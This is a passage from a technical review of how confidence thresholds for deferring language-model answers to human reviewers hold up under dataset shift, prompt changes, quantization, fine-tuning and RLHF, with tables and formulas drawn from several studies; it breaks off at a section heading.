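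The contrast between the first two rows is more puzzling, because both scores ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well in the new environments. With either score, the AUROC was about 0.75 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one. But the frozen threshold fell at a different point in each ranking.

Saeed and colleagues offer the number of options as a plausible reason. Every additional option is another chance for a wrong answer to receive an inflated score, so a top probability of 0.8 may be less trustworthy on a list of 77 than on a list of four. When they varied the length of the list for the bank queries, Qwen3-0.6B chose correctly 81.2% of the time from 5 options, 62.0% from 20 and 18.6% from 77. A threshold on the top probability takes no account of this. The learned score can, because it is a logistic regression that estimates the chance of an error from four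 features:

$$r(x)=\sigma\bigl(b_0+b_1H+b_2\,p_{\max}+b_3\,m+b_4K\bigr).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. $H$ measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, $p_{\max}$ is the top probability, $m$ is the gap between the top two probabilities, and $K$ is the number of options. The model acts if $r(x)$ is at or below the threshold. If $b_4$ is positive, the model needs a more decisive choice to act when there are more options, even though the threshold stays the same.

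### Where the learned score failed

The coverage and risk reported below for the learned score in each environment come from simulated streams of new cases, using the first of the three seeds. The accuracies are averages over all three seeds. On the original tasks, the smaller model was right 78.5% of the time and the larger one 91.4%.

| New environment | Qwen3-0.6B: accuracy | Coverage | Risk | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Coverage | Risk |
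|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank queries, 77 options | 19.2% | 0% | – | 56.3% | 0% | – |
| Finance tweets, 20 options | 38.2% | 0% | – | 59.5% | 0% | – |
| Requests, 16 options | 71.5% | 14.0% | 7.2% | 86.2% | 0% | – |
| MMLU, 4 options | 46.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 71.3% | 66.5% | 16.0% |
| News, topics up to 10:1 | 90.1% | 87.3% | 5.4% | 91.3% | 93.2% | 6.1% |
| News, topics up to 100:1 | 89.0% | 89.0% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 93.5% | 8.6% |
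| Options rotated | 76.8% | 61.4% | 9.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 5.6% |
| Options reworded | 77.6% | 63.4% | 10.3% | 89.8% | 90.5% | 7.2% |
| Near-duplicate option added | 69.3% | 53.4% | 6.5% | 89.1% | 80.3% | 3.8% |

With the larger model, the rule deferred every case in the three environments with long lists of options. This is consistent with a score that relies on the number of options. All six tasks used to set the threshold had short lists, so 16, 20 or 77 options were far outside the range of the regression's data. Deferring everything was reasonable for the bank queries and the tweets, but wasteful for the users' requests, where the larger model was right 86.2% of the time.

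A rule that handles no cases cannot exceed its risk target, and Saeed and colleagues count its risk as zero in their averages. In these streams, the larger model's mean risk was 5.3% over the nine environments, but 7.9% over the six in which it handled any cases. The learned score did better than the top probability partly because it handled no cases in some tasks.

Changing the threshold would not have helped the smaller model on the bank queries or the tweets. Even the 5% of its choices with the highest confidence were wrong 30–60% of the time, so a rule with a 10% error target had to defer nearly everything. This problem is hard to see from ECE, which was only 0.108 on the bank queries. The model's average confidence there was therefore at most about 30%, not far above its accuracy of 19.2%, but its confidence scores could not be used to pick out a group of choices that were safe to act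 on.

The clearest violations of the error target occurred on MMLU. The larger model's error rate exceeded the target in all 50 simulated streams, and the smaller model's did in 98% of them. MMLU questions have four options, like the school science questions among the original tasks, so the number of options didn't show that the data had changed. Saeed and colleagues describe such items as knowledge questions that resemble the familiar data but the model gets wrong with high confidence.

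The researchers also tried a tenth environment, in which they removed the correct option from familiar questions. Every remaining option was wrong, so a good rule would defer every question. A ticket-routing system would face this problem if the company opened a new department and forgot to add it to the list of options. With the learned score, the rule deferred 35.8% of these questions for the smaller model and only 17.2% for the larger one. With the top probability as the score, it deferred about a third for the larger model.

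The three seeds share the same test questions, so the 27 tests behind the violation counts carry much less information than 27 independent tests would. The counts also ignore size, so 10.3% on the reworded options and 27.3% on MMLU each count as one violation. The learned score did not always do better than the top probability. At a 5% target, the larger model had 7 violations with the learned score and 6 with the top probability. Phi-4-mini, which comes from another model family and which the researchers did not fine-tune, had two violations in nine tests with the learned score at the 10% target and none with the top probability.

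### A harder mix of questions

Salem and colleagues tested a smaller change, from one mix of school science questions to a harder one. They used 1,172 questions from ARC Challenge, the source of the science questions above, and took the probability of the chosen option as the score. They set a certified threshold for a 10% target on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set that was half hard and only 17% easy. They repeated this on 500 random splits, first defining "hard" by the model's own low confidence and then by another model's.

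| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials over the target, mix unchanged | 11.0% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| Trials over the target, more questions hard for this model | 47% | 32% | 15% |
| Trials over the target, more questions hard for another model | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Mean risk, mix unchanged | 7.0% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Mean risk, more questions hard for this model | 9.9% | 8.6% | 5.1% |

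Even with no change in the mix, 9–11% of trials exceeded the target, although the certificate allows only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labelled questions. But the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for small samples, so two other causes seem more likely. The procedure searched 100 candidate thresholds without correcting for the search, and a measured error rate can exceed 10% by chance when the true rate is slightly lower.

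Qwen3-4B violated the 10% target in 47% of trials, but mostly by small amounts. Its measured error rates averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, so about half were above 10% but only a few were above 15%. Before the change, the certified threshold kept the mean error rate three points below the target. The harder mix raised the mean almost to the target, so whether a given trial counted as a violation came down to chance.

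The definition of "hard" affects what the experiment tests. Sorting questions by the model's own confidence changes how often each score occurs but hardly affects the model's accuracy at a given score. If "hard" is defined using another model, accuracy at a given score can fall too, because the first model may confidently answer questions that most models get wrong. Violations remained common under this second definition, occurring in 31–39% of trials.

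More extreme changes in difficulty led to either too many errors or too much deferral. With difficulty defined by another model, a threshold set only on easy questions gave Qwen3-4B an error rate of 23.3% on hard ones. With difficulty defined by the model's own confidence, a threshold set only on hard questions deferred every easy question, although one set on easy questions would have let the model answer all of them with an error rate of 0.8%.

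Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions removed nearly all the violations for Qwen and Llama, but they also reduced coverage. To test whether the separate thresholds or the lower coverage had helped, Salem and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of the group thresholds to the harder mix, then tuned a single threshold to give the same coverage. For Qwen3-4B at 35% coverage, the worst-off group exceeded the target in 1% of trials under either method. The original threshold had therefore failed mostly because it let the model answer too many questions.

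### From one exam to another

A threshold moved to a new dataset can also be needlessly strict. Salem and colleagues set a threshold on MMLU-Pro, a harder collection of exam questions with ten options each, and used it on the four-option questions of ARC Challenge. Llama-3.1-8B handled 28.8% of the questions. With a threshold set on ARC Challenge itself, it handled 69.5% and stayed within the target on average. The old threshold would therefore send reviewers more than twice as many cases as necessary, and an operator who tracked only violations of the target would not notice.

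Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B deferred every question when their thresholds were carried from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge. Salem and colleagues attribute this to an overly conservative threshold and a larger shift in the scores, but both models also had zero coverage on MMLU-Pro. They got more than 56% of its questions wrong, so the procedure could not certify a 10% error rate for any useful share of them. The resulting rule was to defer everything, regardless of the dataset.

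A third transfer, from one set of open-ended trivia questions (Natural Questions) to another (TriviaQA), also ended with zero coverage. Coverage remained at zero even when the researchers set the threshold on labelled TriviaQA questions. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a 10% error rate is hard to certify for these models than that the two datasets are incompatible for transfer, which is what the researchers conclude.

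### A new prompt for the same questions

Operators may not realize that rewriting a prompt can affect how well a threshold works. Salem and colleagues kept the ARC Challenge questions and the threshold the same but replaced the default prompt with one in formal academic language or one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The formal prompt did little harm. Selective risk stayed under the 10% target, at 7.8% for Qwen, 9.9% for Llama and 6.2% for Gemma. The reasoning prompt had much larger effects, which differed between models.

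| | Default prompt: risk | Coverage | Reasoning prompt, old threshold: risk | Coverage | Reasoning prompt, new threshold: risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.3% | 86.9% | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 72.9% | 4.3% | 52.5% | 7.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.3% | 52.1% | 4.8% | 35.4% | 7.1% | 46.0% |

Qwen answered about 87 of every 100 questions under the default prompt and got 6 wrong. Under the reasoning prompt, it answered only 67 but got 14 wrong.

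The share of errors among the answers that passed the old threshold nearly tripled, so the reasoning prompt must have changed how Qwen's scores relate to correctness or made the answers themselves worse. If the prompt had only lowered the scores and kept the answers in the same order, the old threshold would have acted like a stricter one. The answers that passed should then have contained a smaller share of errors, provided the scores were at all good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Salem and colleagues say the old threshold became too permissive because reasoning spreads the model's probability more widely. A wider spread would explain the lower coverage but not the higher share of errors among the answers that still passed.

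The last two columns show the loss in performance that no choice of threshold could reverse. Resetting Qwen's threshold brought the error rate back to 6.7%, but coverage fell to 36.0%, less than half its level under the default prompt.

For Llama and Gemma, most of the change seems to be in the scale of the scores. The old threshold became too strict, and resetting it recovered much of the lost coverage at close to the original error rate. Both models still had somewhat lower coverage than under the default prompt, so the new prompt doesn't seem to have made their scores more useful for deciding what to defer. Salem and colleagues, however, think reasoning helped these two models by moving probability towards the correct answer.

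The same researchers tested quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources. Going from 16 bits to 4 lowered the models' accuracy by about three points, and mean selective risk stayed below 10% throughout. The researchers set a new threshold at each precision, so the test doesn't show whether an old threshold would still work. Meeting the risk target at 4 bits greatly reduced Gemma's coverage, from 29.4% to 5.8%, while Qwen's fell from 84.9% to 75.6%. The researchers recommend resetting the threshold whenever the precision changes.

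### Transfers that held up

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports a more successful transfer, for long answers that contain dozens of factual claims. Its method, selective abstraction, splits an answer into single claims and prompts the model for its confidence in each. If the confidence in a claim is below the threshold, the method replaces the claim with a vaguer one that meets the threshold, such as a birth year instead of an exact birth date, or drops the claim if no version does.

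The threshold is chosen using a calibration set of $n$ claims. Each claim is assigned the lowest setting at which it would come out correct, which is zero if it was correct from the start. With these values sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold for a target error rate $\alpha$ is the value at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. For a 10% target, this setting is strict enough for about 90% of the claims to come out correct.

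Goren and colleagues set thresholds on LongFact, whose questions cover 38 subjects, and applied them to FactScore, which asks for biographies. FactScore was harder, with an average area under the risk-coverage curve (0 to 100, lower is better) of 38.5 across five models, compared with 22.1 for LongFact. They found that error rates on FactScore were less favourable than on LongFact but stayed "broadly aligned" with the targets, especially the low ones.

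Several features of the experiment made success easier. Both datasets ask for encyclopaedic facts, and the same automated checker compared claims from both with Wikipedia. The method can rescue a doubtful claim by making it vaguer, an option that a rule with only "act" and "defer" lacks. The researchers averaged the results over five models, so a threshold that was too strict for one model could offset one that was too loose for another. Their formal guarantee is also weaker than a limit on selective risk, because it bounds wrong claims as a share of all claims, counting dropped claims as not wrong.

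*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) carried a threshold to new datasets and a new answering model at once. The systems it studied answer questions about images and can zoom in on details. A small separate model, the selector, estimates whether an answer is correct, whether the zoomed-in crops show the relevant part of the image, and whether the answer agrees with the crops. The confidence score is a weighted sum of these three estimates.

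SIEVES trained a selector on answers from Pixel-Reasoner, an open model, and chose a threshold using held-out questions from one of the training datasets. It then applied that threshold unchanged to answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, on five new benchmarks. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a deferred question scored zero. The SIEVES selector earned an average of 12.2 points per 100 questions, compared with 6.6 for a selector trained only to predict correctness.

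With coverage $c$ and selective risk $r$, the payoff per question is $c(1-3r)$, which is positive only if fewer than a third of the released answers are wrong. SIEVES had a positive payoff on all five benchmarks. A stricter test compares SIEVES with using no deferral rule, which is possible because the researchers also report o3's accuracy.

| Benchmark | o3's accuracy | Points per 100 if o3 answers everything | Points per 100 with the carried threshold |
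|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (small details in photos) | 85.9% | 57.7 | 15.6 |
| HR-Bench-8k (high-resolution photos) | 82.0% | 46.0 | 17.9 |
| AdVQA (questions written to fool models) | 72.4% | 17.2 | 14.3 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (diagrams, tables, aerial images) | 58.7% | −23.9 | 7.0 |
| VizWiz (photos taken by blind users) | 46.9% | −59.3 | 6.3 |
| Mean | | 7.5 | 12.2 |

The carried threshold turned a heavy loss into a small gain on the two hardest benchmarks, but on the other three, o3 would have done better by answering every question. On average, the correctness-only selector did slightly worse than no rule.

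If the scores had remained accurate probabilities, a threshold at the break-even point of two thirds would have deferred only answers that lose points on average, so it could not have done worse than answering everything. On V* Bench, it scored 42 points per 100 questions less than answering everything. The rule must have released at least 16 answers per 100 to earn its 15.6 points, so it deferred at most 84. For those deferred answers to be worth 42 points, at least 83% of them had to be right. The old threshold was therefore much too strict for o3's answers on that benchmark. It limited errors but sent many correct answers to review.

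Checking the visual evidence seems to have helped specifically with transfer to new benchmarks. In tests with Pixel-Reasoner's answers, adding the two evidence scores to the correctness score barely changed average coverage on familiar questions (26.7% to 26.6%), but raised it from 24.1% to 27.0% on the five new benchmarks. These figures use thresholds chosen with the test labels, so they measure how well the scores rank answers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest that a selector that sees only text learns to rely on how confident the answering model sounds, which differs between models, while a selector that sees the image crop can check it directly against the answer.

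### Why some thresholds held

A threshold can still meet its target after accuracy falls. Qwen3-0.6B was wrong on 30.7% of questions when a near-duplicate option was added, and Qwen3-4B was wrong on 28.7% of the MMLU questions. Despite these similar error rates, with the learned score of Saeed and colleagues, the threshold for Qwen3-0.6B met its 10% target and the threshold for Qwen3-4B did not.

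The difference lies in how many of the errors the rule deferred. Let $e$ be the model's error rate on all the new cases, $c$ the coverage and $r^*$ the target. Out of every 100 cases, the rule may release at most $100\,r^*c$ wrong answers, and the model produces $100\,e$ of them. To meet the target, the rule must therefore satisfy

$$\text{share of all errors deferred}\;\ge\;1-\frac{r^*c}{e}.$$

As a model becomes less accurate, its score has to be better at finding errors. With the near-duplicate option, the rule needed to defer 83% of the errors and deferred about 89%. On MMLU, the larger model's rule needed to defer 77% but deferred only about 63%. The smaller model's rule deferred about 91% of its MMLU errors and still failed. It needed to defer 97% because 53.5% of the model's answers were wrong and the rule accepted only 18.2% of cases.

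The effect also depends on whether the new cases are easier or harder. Thresholds moved to easier cases tended to be safe but wasteful, as in the move from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge and on the easier image benchmarks. Thresholds moved to harder cases tended to let through too many errors. The biographies are a partial exception, and there the system could make vaguer claims instead. The evidence is thin, since most tests with a stated risk target used models with at most 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions.

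Falling coverage does not reliably show that a rule is adapting well. Coverage fell with the near-duplicate option, on MMLU and with Qwen's reasoning prompt. With the near-duplicate option, the rule deferred enough of the errors to stay within its target, but in the other two cases at least 16% of the answers it released were wrong.

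## What does supervised fine-tuning do to a threshold?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further on example inputs and answers. The company that automates its support tickets might collect 5,000 replies written by its staff and train the model to produce similar ones. The training changes both the model's replies and the probabilities it assigns to them. If the company keeps its threshold of 0.9, it is applying a number chosen for the original model to the fine-tuned model's scores.

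Fine-tuning can change calibration, ranking or both. Most studies measure only one of them, which is partly why their results seem to conflict.

### Ranking before and after fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports the broadest test of ranking. The researchers fine-tuned six models on each of three tasks: translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The models ranged from BART and Flan-T5, which are small and old, to Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. Twelve confidence scores for each model and task gave 216 combinations. Some scores use token probabilities, and others measure how much the answers vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off (dropout).

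A translation can be partly right, so the researchers needed a measure that works with degrees of quality. They chose the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, they discard answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and track the average quality of the answers that remain. With $A$ for the area under the resulting curve,

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}.$$

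Suppose four translations have qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the score ranks them 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 from most to least confident. The average quality is 0.6 with all four, then 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 as the least confident are removed one at a time, for a mean of 0.725. A perfect order would give 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, for a mean of 0.75. Discarding at random leaves the average at 0.6. The PRR is the score's gain over random divided by the perfect order's gain, which is 0.125/0.15, or 0.83.

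PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures ranking, though the researchers call this calibration. When PRR falls, even a newly chosen threshold captures less of the benefit of a perfect ranking.

After fine-tuning, PRR fell in 112 of the 216 combinations and rose in 104. Of these changes, 43 declines and 47 gains were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that nobody can predict from the original model whether PRR will rise or fall.

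The even split is less informative than it looks because several of the twelve scores measure uncertainty, with higher values meaning less confidence. The researchers explain this in an appendix but do not reverse these scores before counting. For BART on SQuAD, PRR rose by 0.626 with average token probability and fell by 0.638 with average token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Both changes reflect the same improvement, but the second is counted as a decline. In the example above, ranking the four translations in the opposite order would change 0.83 to −0.83.

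Average token probability, whose direction is clear, gives a more useful picture:

| Change in PRR after fine-tuning | Translation | SQuAD | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | +0.21 | +0.63 | −0.47 |
| Flan-T5 | +0.34 | +0.13 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.12 | +0.57 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.09 | +0.08 | −0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.22 |

With this score, ranking improved in 13 of 18 cases. Four of the five declines were in maths, where only the two largest models improved. Fine-tuning therefore looks more helpful and more predictable than the overall count suggests, but six models are too few to establish a rule about model size.

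Some of the gains may come from a poor starting point. Before fine-tuning, the models often continued the text without attempting the task, so the original scores had few real answers to measure. Comparing the model after one epoch (one pass through the training data) with the finished model avoids this problem. On that comparison, ranking by average token probability improved in 15 of 18 cases. The three declines were all on SQuAD. Llama's was 0.115, and the other two were at most 0.01.

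One extra epoch of training can also make a score's ranking noticeably worse. The largest drop in PRR from one epoch to the next was 0.290 across all scores and 0.200 for average token probability. Varying the number of training examples from 100 to 2,000 made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations, and in 13 with the number of training steps held constant.

The researchers then used the scores to pick out correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. AUROC fell in 35 of 72 combinations of model and score. The reversed scores distort this count too. For BART, the AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.454 to 0.330, but if low entropy counts as high confidence, it rose from 0.546 to 0.670.

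With average token probability, AUROC rose for four models after fine-tuning and fell for two. Qwen's fell from 0.687 to 0.553, so a threshold set on the original model would have relied on a moderately useful score that became only slightly better than chance. The other models' AUROCs ranged from 0.465 to 0.639 after fine-tuning. For most of them, a deferral rule would have been of little use on these questions either before or after fine-tuning.

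### Why a familiar wrong answer can score higher

Training on example answers raises the probability of the words in those answers. The model also learns their general style, so it may give a higher probability to any reply in that style, including a wrong one. *Confident in a Confidence Score* describes a model that was asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place. Before fine-tuning, it correctly answered yes with a score of 0.39. Afterwards, it answered no with a score of 0.70. These scores are not probabilities, because they are scaled between the lowest and highest scores on the test set. Even so, a threshold of 0.6 would have sent the right answer to a reviewer and released the wrong one.

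To see how common this was, the researchers compared each answer after one epoch with the finished model's answer. They call an answer relatively overconfident if its confidence rose while its quality fell, and relatively underconfident if the reverse happened. When they measured confidence by average token probability, relative overconfidence was more common than relative underconfidence in 13 of 18 cases. For Llama on SQuAD, 51% of answers became relatively overconfident and 12% relatively underconfident. For Flan-T5, relative underconfidence was more common on all three tasks. In translation, 80% of its answers improved while losing confidence.

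Confidence often changed when the answer's quality did not. The score ranked some pairs of answers correctly in one epoch and incorrectly in the next. For BART and Flan-T5 on SQuAD and maths, up to 99.9% of the pairs whose confidence order flipped had no matching change in quality.

Similarity to the training data may explain part of this. On SQuAD and maths, test questions that more closely resembled their nearest neighbour in the training set tended to get higher confidence, although the relationship was weak. If the company trains its model on hundreds of refund tickets and then changes its refund policy, new refund tickets will still closely resemble the training examples. The model may then apply the old policy and give wrong answers with high confidence.

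For agreement scores, the researchers report the opposite tendency, towards underconfidence. They tested this with a single score, which sums the squared differences in wording between answers produced with dropout:

$$\sum_{i,j}\bigl(1-\mathrm{BLEU}(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\bigr)^2.$$

BLEU measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps, so this number rises when the answers disagree. If fine-tuning makes the model repeat itself more consistently, the number falls, and anyone who reads it as confidence will wrongly conclude that the model has become less confident. The reported underconfidence may therefore be the same overconfidence measured on a reversed scale. An operator should not count on agreement among answers to offset inflated probabilities.

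### When fine-tuning improves calibration

Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen3 models whose frozen thresholds are discussed in the previous section, and calibration improved greatly. They penalized drift from the original model's next-word probabilities, then fitted a temperature on held-out cases from the training tasks. Neither step used labels from the nine new environments.

| | Qwen3-0.6B: average ECE | Accuracy | Qwen3-4B: average ECE | Accuracy |
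|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.289 | 57.5% | 0.182 | 80.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.126 | 64.2% | 0.126 | 80.1% |
| After temperature scaling | 0.087 | 64.2% | 0.078 | 80.1% |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the smaller model's improvement and about half of the larger one's. The larger model became much better calibrated without becoming more accurate.

The penalty itself may account for little of the improvement in calibration. With a single random seed, the smaller model's ECE on the familiar tasks fell from 0.178 before fine-tuning to 0.057 with the full penalty and 0.066 without it. The penalty mainly preserved the model's ordinary writing. Without it, 85 of 100 written replies ran on past the chosen option. This comparison covered only familiar tasks, so the penalty could still matter for calibration in new environments.

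Lower ECE did not reliably make the deferral rules safer. The researchers set a new threshold on the top probability for each version of the model, with a target error rate of 10%. The original Qwen3-4B stayed within the target in all nine environments. After fine-tuning and temperature scaling, it exceeded the target in one or two, depending on the seed, at similar coverage. Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the target in seven environments before these changes and five after. The counts are small, but the benefit was less clear than the fall in ECE alone would suggest.

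Better calibration also changes what an old threshold does. On the finance tweets, the original Qwen3-0.6B was right 27.6% of the time and had an ECE of 0.582. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 86%. After fine-tuning and temperature scaling, it was right 38.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.114, so its average confidence was at most about 50%. A threshold chosen for the original model would now accept far fewer answers. That would help on those tweets, where most answers were wrong, but on an easier task it could send many correct answers to reviewers.

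### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. This limits how much the model can change, so LoRA might damage calibration less than full fine-tuning does.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B, a model that had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Full fine-tuning on example instructions and answers generally raised ECE, and the increase grew over three epochs while accuracy stayed roughly stable. With LoRA, ECE often changed by only about 0.001 as training continued, and on MMLU one epoch improved calibration. Instructions generated by a GPT model harmed calibration more than those written by volunteers, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the human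 examples.

Different starting points may explain some of the contrast with Saeed and colleagues. Their models had already learned to follow instructions and were highly overconfident at the start, so they had more room to improve than a model that was already reasonably calibrated.

LoRA's advantage is less consistent on older classification models. In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on six language tasks. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, ECE was 0.072 with full fine-tuning and 0.036 with LoRA, while accuracy rose only from 92.6% to 93.1%. LoRA had the higher ECE on film-review sentiment (0.046 against 0.035) and on a small test of logical entailment (0.124 against 0.104), but neither difference is larger than the variation between full fine-tuning runs. They conclude that the effect depends on the task.

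Neither of these LoRA comparisons tests whether an old threshold still means the same thing after fine-tuning. An operator could use LoRA, see a lower ECE and still release more wrong answers at a threshold of 0.9 than before.

### Accuracy holds while the scores move

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) kept old thresholds in place while using LoRA to fine-tune five models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on one task after another. Their thresholds were cut-offs for conformal prediction sets, which include every option whose probability is above the cut-off. They aimed for 90% conformal coverage, meaning that 90% of the sets contain the right answer. Conformal coverage is different from the coverage of a deferral rule.

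Fine-tuning can reduce conformal coverage without changing the model's answers. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the third is correct. If the conformal set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.08, it contains all three. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, so the set contains only the first. The model picks the same wrong option both times. But a rule that acts only when the set has one option, or only when the top probability reaches 0.9, would defer the case before fine-tuning and act on the wrong answer afterward.

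Across the five models and seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, conformal coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. The gap between conformal coverage and accuracy was largest in Llama-3 8B, whose coverage fell from 92% to 61% over a sequence of tasks while its accuracy stayed within three points of where it began.

The direction could change from one task to the next. In one run, Shihab and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on six tasks in the order of the columns below and tested each old cut-off after every stage:

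| Test task | Accuracy at start | Conformal coverage at start | After film reviews | After paraphrases | After grammar | After inference | After question matching | After entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 80% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 91% | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| Paraphrases | 63% | 92% | 76% | 99% | 67% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Inference | 30% | 87% | 34% | 70% | 67% | 97% | 80% | 100% |
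| Question matching | 39% | 87% | 64% | 96% | 45% | 92% | 96% | 98% |

Shihab and colleagues highlight the inference task, where conformal coverage fell by 53 points after training on film reviews while accuracy changed by two points. This example is weaker than it appears because the task has three options, so the model's accuracy of around 30% was no better than guessing and had little room to fall. On film reviews, which the model could judge fairly well from the start, coverage stayed close to 90% except for one drop to 75%. The Llama result and the averages are better evidence that thresholds fail in models that can do the task.

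Methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks preserved accuracy much better than conformal coverage. On a mixed sequence of tasks, plain fine-tuning lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy by 8.3 points and its conformal coverage by 33.1 points. Mixing in old training examples reduced these losses to 1.7 and 22.8 points. In the Pythia run, changes in accuracy explained only 18% of the variation in conformal coverage, while changes in the distribution of scores explained 89%. The 89% figure is partly a result of how conformal coverage is defined, as the share of scores on one side of the cut-off.

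Choosing new thresholds from 200 labelled cases per task reduced the average loss in conformal coverage from 20.6 points to 1.5. Shihab and colleagues take this as proof that the old thresholds caused the loss and that the models had not lost any ability. But restoring coverage doesn't show that ranking was preserved. A low enough threshold will always bring conformal coverage back to 90%, if necessary by putting nearly every option in the set. A rule that acts only on single-option sets would then defer almost every case.

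The same problem can arise with the support tickets. Suppose the model gets 800 of 1,000 tickets right both before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, 500 replies score at least 0.9 and 25 of those are wrong, a selective risk of 5%. Afterwards, 800 replies score at least 0.9 and 96 of those are wrong, a selective risk of 12%. Because accuracy is unchanged and the model now handles more tickets, a manager could easily mistake the change for progress.

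The company can restore both the old error rate and the old coverage by raising the threshold if the new model's 500 highest-scoring replies contain no more errors than before. If 25 of them are wrong, the ranking is as good as before at that coverage, and a higher threshold brings selective risk back to 5%. If 60 are wrong, the error rate is 12% even at the old coverage. Raising the threshold further would send more tickets to staff and might still not bring the error rate down to 5%.

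## Does RLHF make an old threshold too permissive?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This process doesn't directly reward the model for giving probabilities that match its accuracy. If it makes those probabilities more extreme, answers that were previously deferred will pass a threshold chosen before RLHF.

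Suppose a model chooses between two options. It computes a number called a logit for each and converts the logits into probabilities. The model gives option A a probability of 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1, and it is right on 80% of such questions. If training multiplies every logit by 2.5, it raises the odds to the power of 2.5:

$$4^{2.5}=32,\qquad \frac{32}{33}\approx 0.97.$$

The model still picks A and is still right 80% of the time, but its confidence is now 0.97, so a rule with a threshold of 0.9 releases the answer. The rule also now releases every answer whose old confidence was between about 0.71 and 0.9.

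The operator can restore the old rule by converting the threshold in the same way. A threshold of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and

$$9^{2.5}=243,\qquad \frac{243}{244}\approx 0.996.$$

A threshold of 0.996 on the new scores accepts exactly the answers that 0.9 accepted before, so coverage and selective risk are unchanged.

### When converting the threshold works

The conversion works in this example because a single increasing function turns every old score into its new one. If the function differs between tasks, no single new threshold can reproduce the old rule's decisions. Suppose training multiplies the logits by 2.5 on billing questions but by 4 on technical ones. A technical answer with an old score of 0.80, which the old rule would have deferred, now has odds of 256 to 1, or a score of 0.9961, and just clears the new threshold.

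With three or more options, even multiplying the logits by the same number on all tasks can change how answers rank by confidence. Say a model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.62, 0.38 and 0, and those of another 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. After training multiplies the logits by 2.5, the top probabilities are 0.77 and 0.89, so the second question's answer now ranks higher. An operator who can see all the logits can divide them by 2.5 to recover the original probabilities, but the top probability alone isn't enough to do this.

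When the score is based on agreement among sampled answers, the operator may be unable to raise the threshold far enough. If the operator samples ten answers to the first example, the original model has a 38% chance of giving option A at least nine times, and the sharpened model has a 96% chance. The operator cannot raise the threshold to 0.996 with only ten samples. The strictest possible rule requires all ten answers to agree, and the sharpened model meets it 74% of the time.

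There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that RLHF multiplies all logits by the same number. Developers usually penalize the model for drifting from its original probabilities. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and drift, the new probabilities $p'$ satisfy

$$\log\frac{p'_A}{p'_B}=\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}+\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for the two answers and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore adds to the log-odds an amount that depends on the rewards. It acts like a multiplier only if the reward gap grows in proportion to the original log-odds. Suppose the original model gives 0.80 to its answers to two questions. If the reward gap is $2\beta$ for one question and zero for the other, the new scores are 0.97 and 0.80. If the reward model prefers the first answer only for its tone, the new order contains no extra information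 about which answer is right.

### Early evidence of overconfidence

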